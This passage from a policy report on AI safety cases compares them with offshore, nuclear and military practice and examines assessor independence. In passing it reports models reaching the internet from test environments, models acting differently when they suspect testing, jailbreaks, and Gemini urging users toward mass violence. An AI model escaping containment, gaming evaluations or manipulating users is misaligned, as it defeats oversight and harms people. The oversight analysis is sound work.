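In the second row, for example, a reviewer who doubted the figure of ten at release would not have to settle the question then, because the developer would have committed to a number at which its case fails. The developer could still set the limits too loosely, so the reviewer should examine them before release as carefully as the original evidence.

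A faulty indicator can make a safety case seem stronger. If a filter stops screening some conversations, it will find fewer harmful requests, and the claim that few people attempt attacks will seem better supported. Anthropic's eleven-month gap suggests that such faults can last a long time. A developer can guard against this by regularly testing the filter on conversations it should catch and reopening the case if it misses them.

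Indicators also need a response that staff cannot easily waive. OpenAI's on-call staff waived the response to the June 2026 alert. For harms that happen quickly, such as network attacks, the system would have to suspend access automatically, and people would investigate afterwards.

Developers cannot set indicators for dangers that nobody has thought of, so periodic outside review is still useful. METR (2026) prefers regular assessments of a whole company to a single assessment of one model at release. An outside reviewer could check whether the indicators still cover the main risks, and whether staff acted when an indicator passed its limit.

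### How much risk is acceptable?

Somebody also has to set the standard for "safe enough". Under the EU Code the developer sets it, though the AI Office can disagree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would weigh benefits against catastrophic risk.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Under version 3, Anthropic instead explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and it may take into account the danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have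 one, it still promises a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, with delays if needed.

The argument about rivals has some force, since a pause by one company might not make the world safer. But every developer can make the same argument, and then none has to meet a fixed limit. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

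Three kinds of rule can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose reviewers agree that Heron 3, a later hypothetical model, has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 1,000 people. A rival's model that is already on sale has a 1-in-50,000 chance. Heron 3 would bring $2 billion a year in benefits, and the reviewers count each death as a loss of $10 million.

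| Rule | Result for Heron 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit: less than 1 in 10 million a year, the figure Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration | 100 times too risky | Withhold |
| Comparison: no riskier than a model already on sale | Half the rival's risk | Release |
| Benefits must exceed expected harm | $2 billion against $100,000 | Release |

If the rival's model had a 1-in-a-million chance instead, the developer would also have to withhold Heron 3 under the comparison, although Heron 3 had not changed.

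The public can debate a numerical limit in advance, and competition can't loosen it. But it is difficult to prove that a model meets the limit. Nobody can test directly for a 1-in-10-million yearly risk, and a calculated risk that small could be wrong because of the hidden errors that Ord and colleagues described. A limit for each model also doesn't cap the total risk from many models.

Comparing a new model with an older one is easier because assessors can run the same tests on both, and some of their errors will affect both results equally. But the comparison depends on the older model being acceptable, and perhaps nobody has properly examined it. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases could reach 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times the original. The EU's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models avoids this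 because it allows no increase.

Weighing benefits against risks accounts for what people lose when a useful model stays off the market. But with $2 billion in benefits, Heron 3 would pass this test unless its yearly chance of killing 1,000 people reached 1 in 5, a limit few legislators would defend. The developer also usually knows the most about the benefits and has the strongest reason to overstate them.

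A legislature could combine the rules by setting a ceiling on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and requiring developers whose models fall below it to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Elected officials have a better claim than developers or assessors to choose the ceiling, because it determines how much danger the public must accept. Assessors are better placed to estimate whether a model is below it.

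The law would also have to specify how sure the assessors must be. Going by METR's review, a rule based on best guesses would have allowed Anthropic's July models, but a rule requiring assessors to be confident based on the company's report would have stopped them.

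## Have safety cases made other industries safer?

In Britain, an offshore oil or gas installation may not operate until a regulator accepts its safety case. The industry has become safer since this rule took effect, but nobody has separated the effect of safety cases from that of other changes. In British military aviation, a known type of fault destroyed an aircraft shortly after it was judged safe in a safety case.

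### From Piper Alpha to a legal duty

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation and have it accepted before starting work, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* made this a legal requirement from May 31, 1993.

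The rules required operators to show that they had adequate systems for managing safety and that they had reduced, or would reduce, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, had accepted its safety case.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the first safety case reviews. Assessors sent the operator an Issue Note when they found a problem. A Level 1 note meant HSE could not accept the case until the operator resolved the issue, and a Level 2 note meant the issue might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent 13 Level 1 and 575 Level 2 notes.

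Some of these notes led to physical changes. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to add heat protection to the route to the lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that the risk to its crew was tolerable and did not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. In a limited sample, however, only about 10% of notes led to tangible safety improvements. Operators settled the rest by clarifying their arguments or sending more information.

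HSE thought the reviews might have had at least as much effect indirectly, because operators who knew an expert would examine their case had a reason to find problems first. This is plausible, but HSE could not measure it.

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). The operator of a production platform must normally submit its case at least six months before starting work. It must follow the procedures in the case, review the case thoroughly at least every five years, and get any material change accepted before the change takes effect. The regulator can order a revision and, if it finds the new version unacceptable, suspend the case, which shuts the installation down. An independent verifier examines the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents, and may not check anything it has been responsible for.

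Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that licence conditions require a plant's operator to justify safety when it builds, commissions, runs, modifies and dismantles the plant. ONR accepts that an early case will mostly set out intentions and principles, but the case for an operating plant needs far more evidence and analysis.

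### What the accident figures can show

HSE's 1995 evaluation compared the risk on 13 installations before and after the repairs that operators had promised in their safety cases. The operators themselves estimated that the repairs, if completed, would cut expected deaths from about four a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction.

Deaths have since become rare. Oil and Gas Advancement, citing HSE figures, reports eight offshore deaths in the ten years to 2014/15, and HSE (2022) counted four in the ten years to 2021. No one died in 2024, and *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), from the industry's trade body OEUK, reports that the year was the fifth in a row without a major oil or gas leak.

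Other signs are less reassuring. In 2018, HSE warned the offshore industry about stagnating safety standards, according to HSE Review's *Offshore industry engaging "on an unprecedented level," says UK HSE*. In 2024, HSE inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor or worse, the training firm Astutis reports, and OEUK found that the rate of personal injuries rose. A regulator's acceptance of a safety case therefore does not guarantee that the operator runs the installation well.

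None of these figures isolates the effect of safety cases. After Piper Alpha, the government also required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines and wrote new rules on fire and explosion. Companies redesigned platforms, ran more equipment remotely and sent fewer people offshore. Some acted before 1993 because they expected the new law. In HSE's survey of 21 companies, nine said the safety case rules had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report. Every installation had to comply, so researchers cannot compare British platforms with and without safety cases.

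Disasters like Piper Alpha are also too rare for a comparison over time. Suppose one would happen on average every 50 years without safety cases, and that safety cases halve the rate. The chance of no such disaster in the 33 years since the rules took effect would then be:

without safety cases: 0.98³³ ≈ 51%

with safety cases: 0.99³³ ≈ 72%

Thirty-three years without a disaster would be only about 1.4 times as likely if safety cases worked that well as if they didn't, so the record is weak evidence that they do.

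In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York found little serious research on whether safety cases are worth their cost. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. They described accounts of successful large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three support safety cases, which makes this finding more credible.

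Critics compare safety cases with other ways to spend the same money. Offshore operators had spent or committed about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying by the end of 1995. Some of them might have prevented more accidents by spending that money on equipment or training. Some critics prefer detailed rules for each industry, which are easier for a regulator to check. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call for studies that test rival explanations against each other.

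Buhl and colleagues note that engineers who work with safety cases mostly consider them effective. In HSE's surveys, all but one of the 16 oil companies said that the rules had also improved their operations abroad, and 72% of the offshore workers surveyed felt more confident that their employers were managing risks. These opinions are some evidence that safety cases help, because workers would notice if nothing had changed, but people can feel safer than they are.

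### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had just refuelled in the air, and leaking fuel had reached a very hot pipe.

BAE Systems, a defence company, drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the firm QinetiQ served as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*).

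Haddon-Cave gave more detail in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The designers had put fuel close to pipes that reached 400 degrees, in a bay with no system for putting out fires. The safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including this one, which destroyed the aircraft. Its writers had not involved the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, very few of whom even knew the document existed. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation.

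Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and found the same faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, wrote long documents, partly to justify their fees. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring wear. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the right process, but seldom whether the argument was any good.

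Rail inspectors had noticed the last of these faults years earlier. In evidence to Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, a former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. The question of whether the safety case itself was adequate was "seldom asked". In the terms used for AI, the auditors carried out compliance audits but seldom adequacy assessments.

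Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the military keep them but write them in-house, make them shorter and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because the existing name encouraged people to assume safety. The Ministry of Defence considered the new name but rejected it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Military aviation has kept safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual for writing them, *MASSC Issue 3*, devotes a chapter to pitfalls such as those in the Nimrod case.

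### Does a duty to argue for safety bias the search for danger?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises one of her main objections as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. If so, better safety case writers would not fully solve the problem, because the bias comes from the task.

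Suppose a manager asks engineers to show that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, cannot coach a beginner in laboratory work. The engineers will tend to collect tests that Heron fails, and may stop when they have enough. If the manager instead asks how a beginner could get the most help from Heron, they will keep changing the prompts and tools until something works. If nothing works, that is much better evidence of safety than the first set of tests.

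Confirmation bias may also affect regulators. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae described Leveson's concern that officials who read a well-made argument adopt its writers' mindset when they should act as adversaries. According to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

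Safety cases also take time. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. It gives the Nimrod as an example.

Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, replied to Rae by asking why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation do not suffer from the same bias. Another message in the debate, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, argues that some companies present the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors treat it the same way. This is one experienced person's impression, but it points to a gap in Leveson's argument. A manufacturer that supplies the evidence has a reason to make it favourable, whether or not the law calls the result a safety case. Leveson would need to show that safety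 cases make the bias worse than other methods do, and nobody seems to have measured this.

Defenders also propose ways to counter the bias, such as changing what the writer has to argue. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at York, told the Nimrod inquiry that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where more work is needed. Recording defeaters, the reasons to doubt each claim, has a similar purpose and helps reviewers, but writers choose which doubts to record and may pick those they can answer.

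Having someone independent look for reasons to doubt the case addresses that weakness. Kelly warned that projects often have people who can build a safety case but lack people who can criticise one. Independence alone is not enough, since the flawed Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser. It is a separate question whether assessors can be tough on the developers who pay them.

The best answer to Leveson is a regulator that can refuse to accept a safety case. HSE's 588 serious Issue Notes suggest that its assessors did not simply adopt the operators' point of view, and the threat of refusal made the owner of one unsafe rig give up. But the regulator must also be willing to use this power. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulator's culture among the main criticisms of assurance cases. A regulator that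 shares the industry's assumptions would accept the same weak arguments, and its approval might lead the public to trust them more.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for AI partly because they let developers choose suitable methods as the technology changes. This answer to critics who prefer detailed rules is stronger for AI than for oil platforms, because regulators need long experience to write such rules well and have less of it with AI. Still, as the York researchers warn, AI cannot claim the credibility of older industries without using their methods, and some of those methods depend on conditions that frontier AI does not meet.

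**Failure history.** Offshore engineers learn from small failures. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that operators had 77 oil or gas leaks in 2022, each of which could show how a bigger fire might start. AI developers have only a short record of serious incidents and no catastrophe to study, but they can repeat many tests easily. AISI was able to have one model attack its hardest network twelve times, whereas an offshore operator cannot repeatedly burn platforms to study major fires.

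Accident records are useful only if somebody acts on them. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft leaked fuel through the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to treat the leaks as normal. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff similarly let a hacking test continue after an alert.

An offshore safety case can remain useful for years because a platform changes slowly. One of the 13 installations in HSE's study had started up in 1968. A frontier model may have a successor within months, and its developer may give it better tools even sooner. The Nimrod safety case described an aircraft that no longer matched its drawings after decades of service. An AI safety case can become outdated in the same way within weeks.

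Engineers know how leaking fuel catches fire, so someone inspecting the Nimrod's bay for fire risks could have found the danger without a test. Nobody can reliably find dangerous behavior by inspecting Heron's weights, so claims about the model rest mainly on tests.

The systems around the model are easier to understand. A traditional hazard analysis covers what happens if each barrier fails, and could have identified the routes by which models reached the internet from test environments in 2026. The comparison with older industries is therefore quite close for containment, access controls and alarms.

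An AI model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so its test results may not show how it will behave in use. Pipes and fire doors on an oil platform behave the same way whether or not an inspector is present. People who misuse AI also look for jailbreaks, whereas oil and gas can leak through a weak valve without anyone looking for one.

Security engineers are used to opponents who hide and adapt, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. An AI safety case needs expertise from both, so its reviewers should include people skilled at attacking safeguards.

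**Speed of release.** British law normally gives the offshore regulator six months to review a new production platform. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. If each had needed a six-month review, OpenAI would have submitted the later model while officials were still examining the earlier one. The regulator could review a model faster if it had already seen most of the safety argument, but assessors would have less time to find what the developer missed.

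### Lessons that carry over

The nuclear practice of making the case in stages suits AI well. HSE found that some offshore companies submitted design cases too late for its comments to have much effect on the project. A detailed case almost inevitably comes late, so ONR accepts an early case with less detail. An AI developer could likewise submit a short case on containment before training, then add test results before internal use and again before release.

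The people who run the system should help write the safety case. For Heron, that would include the engineers who maintain the test networks and the staff who answer alarms at night. They know which alerts people ignore. A consultant, or a policy team working only from the company's written procedures, could easily describe a response that nobody has practised.

Offshore operators also have a legal duty to follow their own safety case. An AI law could put the same duty on developers, so that a regulator could enforce a developer's promise to fix dangerous jailbreaks within a month. The Nimrod example shows that checking compliance is not enough, so assessors would still have to judge the safety case itself.

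A regulator can refuse approval even when the technology is poorly understood. It needs this power more when the evidence is weak, because otherwise the developer decides how to treat the uncertainty. But older industries give little guidance on how much evidence should be enough for AI. A long record without accidents misled the Nimrod's assessors, and frontier models have no such record.

Britain also had to allow time for the first reviews. Operators had submitted safety cases for all 216 existing installations by the end of November 1993, and they could keep the installations running while HSE reviewed the cases. Sixteen months later, HSE had accepted 89, although the reviews were one of its highest priorities. A government that imposed the same duty on AI developers would have far fewer of them to review, but it would need enough qualified reviewers to keep up with models that change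 much faster than platforms.

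## Can assessors be independent, and are there enough of them?

Assessors can report freely only if they can displease the developer without losing work or access. In 2026 the developer usually chooses the assessor, sets the time allowed and decides whether to invite it back, and in some cases also pays. An experiment with pollution auditors in India found that reports became far more accurate when someone other than the audited company chose and paid the auditor. The same reform would be harder in AI, where only a few dozen organisations do this work and most depend on developers for access.

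### How findings bend without fraud

An assessor who wants to be invited back can favor a developer without writing anything false, by focusing on harms the developer has already dealt with, accepting a test period that is too short, or describing a serious weakness in mild words. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's 2026 auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to holding back so that developers will invite them again.

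Suppose an assessor earns $1 million a year from the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, and expects the work to last five years. If a harsh report makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to switch assessors, it costs the assessor $1 million on average. The assessor can work this out without any threat from the developer.

Letting the developer choose its assessor biases the result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose three careful assessors each have an independent 50% chance of judging Heron safe enough. A developer that is assigned one of them gets a favourable report half the time. A developer that can sound out all three and hire the most encouraging one gets a favourable report 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The public sees one honest report and doesn't learn what the other two assessors thought.

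Bond sellers could shop for ratings in much this way before the 2008 financial crisis, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, pointed out to Jefferson Public Radio. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

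Developers can also limit an assessment by allowing little time for it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit. It got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. An accurate report on four days of testing can still mislead readers who assume the assessor had enough time.

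Assessors can have ties to developers even when they take no payment from them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies." It works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and some of the people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but readers still cannot calculate how much to discount its findings.

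Assessors can also be tied to developers through their careers. An assessor may hope to work for the developer later, or may be a former employee who still owns its shares. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares until some time later. An assessor who still held shares would lose money if a critical report reduced the company's value.

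### Enron and PIP

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company, and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. One of Andersen's accounting experts objected to Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in 2001 Andersen stopped the expert from advising on the account. Enron had been hiding debts and inflating its profits. It went bankrupt that December, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

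Congress responded by creating a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and by restricting the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Duflo and colleagues report that three former chairmen of the US securities regulator also argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

Anthropic has an arrangement with some of the same features. In September 2026 it brought in staff of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as embedded assessors. Accenture has a separate deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for the assessment directly because of its "importance and urgency", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety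 gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Accenture could lose both deals if Faculty's staff upset Anthropic, though there is no evidence that they have held anything back.

In the second failure, the certifier did not know about the fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. Under European rules, a manufacturer chose and paid a private certifier to check its quality system. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the illegal material. By the time French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, several hundred thousand women around the world had the implants.

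In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the products, though they had to act on signs of a problem. A certifier that did more than the rules required would have cost more and annoyed its customers, who could switch to another. PIP's case is awkward for Koivula and Tlaie, who offer Germany's TÜV inspection associations as a model for AI. After a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen arranged regular inspections, which led to the first of these associations. The associations have a long record with boilers and cars, but that did not protect PIP's customers from a weak inspection.

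### The Gujarat experiment

Neither story proves that the payment arrangement caused the failure, because companies with independent auditors can also deceive them. Duflo and colleagues tested this directly with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor each year to measure their emissions. Under the rules, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

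The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half in a reformed system and left the rest under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
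3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the pool paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the re-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

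| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%. The clearest sign that auditors invented readings is that the dust readings bunched together, while real emissions were spread much more widely. Auditors apparently picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Some bunching remained under the reform, so the reform did not end false reporting.

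Incentives changed what the audit firms reported. The change cannot have come simply from attracting more honest auditors, because 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at the same time in 2010, and these firms reported more violations where they did not depend on the plant.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which rarely closed plants or cut off their power for small breaches but usually did so when emissions exceeded ten times the limit. They tentatively put the cost at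 $1,300 a plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The experiment introduced all the reforms together, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers did not assign it at random. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. If nobody re-checked the audits, auditors could take higher pay without doing the work, and if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

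In 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines requiring random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that promotes such experiments.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to other industries or countries, but they think the underlying conflict of interest exists wherever a company hires its own auditor. AI has the same conflict, so the finding is good evidence that the present arrangement is risky. It is less clear whether the reforms they tested would work in AI.

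In Gujarat, the plants' power over auditors came mainly from money, and paying auditors from a common pool removed it. AI developers also control assessors' access. METR already works without fees but still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and a pool wouldn't change that. To remove the developers' power, a law would also have to guarantee access, including a minimum period for testing.

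AI assessments are also harder to re-check than pollution readings. Pollution has a true level that a second laboratory can measure within days. A second assessor could likewise repeat some AI tests, such as a model's attack on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network. But no instrument can measure whether Heron's safeguards are adequate, and two careful, honest assessors could disagree. If a regulator punished assessors whose judgments differed from the re-check, they would learn to give the answer they expected other assessors to give.

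Random re-checks work less well when each assessor writes few reports. If inspectors re-check a random 20% of reports, an auditor who files 20 false ones has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of escaping re-checks on all of them. An assessor of frontier AI that writes two major reports a year would have a 64% chance of escaping re-checks on both. To bring that chance down to 1%, a regulator would have to re-check nearly every report, which takes about as many skilled people as writing them.

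Random assignment also works best when the assessors are interchangeable. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were available to measure the same few pollutants at hundreds of similar plants. In frontier AI, an expert in laboratory biology cannot stand in for an expert in network attacks. An assessor also needs weeks to learn one developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings, which would reduce how often assessors must learn a new developer's systems but give the two sides time to grow close.

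One advantage of a small field is that assessors have more reputation to lose, because everyone in it would hear about a dishonest report. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can encourage better audits, but say US experience shows that concentration isn't enough without oversight.

Plants in Gujarat cut pollution because the regulator could use accurate reports to shut them down. An accurate report on Heron would do less good if it went only to a committee of the developer's board.

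### Who assesses frontier models in 2026

Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Only some of them examine catastrophic risks. Published figures for those most involved are incomplete, and the table gives the ones available.

| Body | Kind | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Fewer than 50 full-time | About $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026 |
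| Vals AI | Company | About 30, up from eight earlier in the year | A $40 million funding round in August 2026 |
| EU AI Office's evaluation unit | Government | 36 in July 2026 | Public budget |
| Under Secretary's office in the FRONTIER Act | Proposed government office | None yet | No budget in the bill |

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reports, so its funding has grown very quickly. Apart from its leaders, METR lists about 25 technical staff, who run tests, review developers' risk reports, investigate incidents and do basic research. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR has hired graduates of leading doctoral programmes and made contractors permanent staff.

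Apollo Research and Transluce are also small specialists. Their assessments at OpenAI are four-month and six-week projects. Unlike METR, Apollo argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair payment.

Commercial firms can grow faster, but their skills may not match the need. Vals AI builds tests of how well models do particular industries' work, which is very different from judging whether a model could escape its developer's control. The big accounting and consulting firms could supply people to check records and procedures. That would help more with the compliance audits that Illinois requires from 2028, where the evidence is mostly documents, than with adequacy assessments.

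Demand for assessors is about to rise. If each of the six companies in the White House Accord took on a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 assessors. That is as many as the EU's entire evaluation unit has, and more than METR's listed technical staff. The Accord allows much smaller reviews, so the companies can comply with fewer assessors.

The EU's enforcement unit had 36 people when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Charities are paying for some of the work that enforcement depends on. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, judges that the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards. It backed a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. The tests are meant for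 a group of organisations that supports the Office. After FAR.AI found in earlier work that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, Google cut how often the model complied by more than 50 percentage points. METR also has a small contract with the Office.

In the United States, most of the work under the FRONTIER Act would fall to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates in one line of its definitions. The official would have to write the rules on safety frameworks and on licensing assessors, then review licence applications and the assessors' reports. The bill authorises no budget and no special pay for technical experts, and it provides only limited power to charge fees. An earlier draft gave comparable duties to CAISI, the existing testing body, with $100 million a year for three years and freedom to pay experts more than the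 normal government scale. Congress could still add the money, but without it the new office would have trouble judging whether the assessors it licensed were any good.

Shared tools can help existing assessors do somewhat more work. METR has published the software it uses to run large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors form consortia or hire subcontractors, so that no single organisation needs experts in every subject. They also propose tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialities. None of these measures quickly produces people who can outthink a developer's own engineers, and the supply of such people has grown more slowly than funding.

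### Ways to choose and pay assessors

Each of the proposed remedies cuts one of the ties between assessor and developer and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Unqualified or openly partial assessors | The developer's choice among licensed assessors, and its payments to them |
| Levy on developers | Direct payment by the client | Control of access; the question of who runs the fund |
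| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Too few interchangeable assessors |
| Refusing payment | Fees as a source of pressure | Control of access; dependence on donors |
| Cooling-off periods | Quick moves between developer and assessor | Friendships and unsold shares; a smaller pool of experts |
| Government assessors | Commercial dependence | Political pressure, low pay and slow hiring |

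Freedman argues that without government oversight, assessors would depend on the largest developers for income and could "start rubber-stamping stuff", as he told CNBC. Fathom promoted licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) and helped draft the FRONTIER Act's language. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has told one of the bill's sponsors that the company supports the IVO provision. But Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and the threat of losing certification did little while nobody re-checked their reports.

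Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Congress created after Enron. It could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This oversight would make an auditor's licence more credible, but the new body would compete with auditors for the same few experts.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy of 0.05% on the leading developers' capital spending on general-purpose AI. The money would go into a fund that chooses and pays the assessors. At 2025 spending levels, between $19 billion and $100 billion a company, each developer would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the deepest audits would cost several million dollars a year, so even the smaller sum would probably pay for one.

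The fund's independence would depend on its governance. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, start the fund and that an independent nonprofit run it, with advice from industry and civil society. If contributions were voluntary, a developer unhappy with the assessors could stop paying. A compulsory government levy would be safer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

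**Random assignment.** In the Heron example, random assignment would cut the chance of a favourable report from 87.5% to 50%, which reflects the assessors' actual views. This requires enough qualified candidates. If only two teams could assess biological weapons risks and one had a conflict of interest, the developer would know in advance which team would be drawn. Most of the benefit comes from taking the choice away from the developer, so a regulator could start by assigning assessors itself from a short list and draw lots once the list grew.

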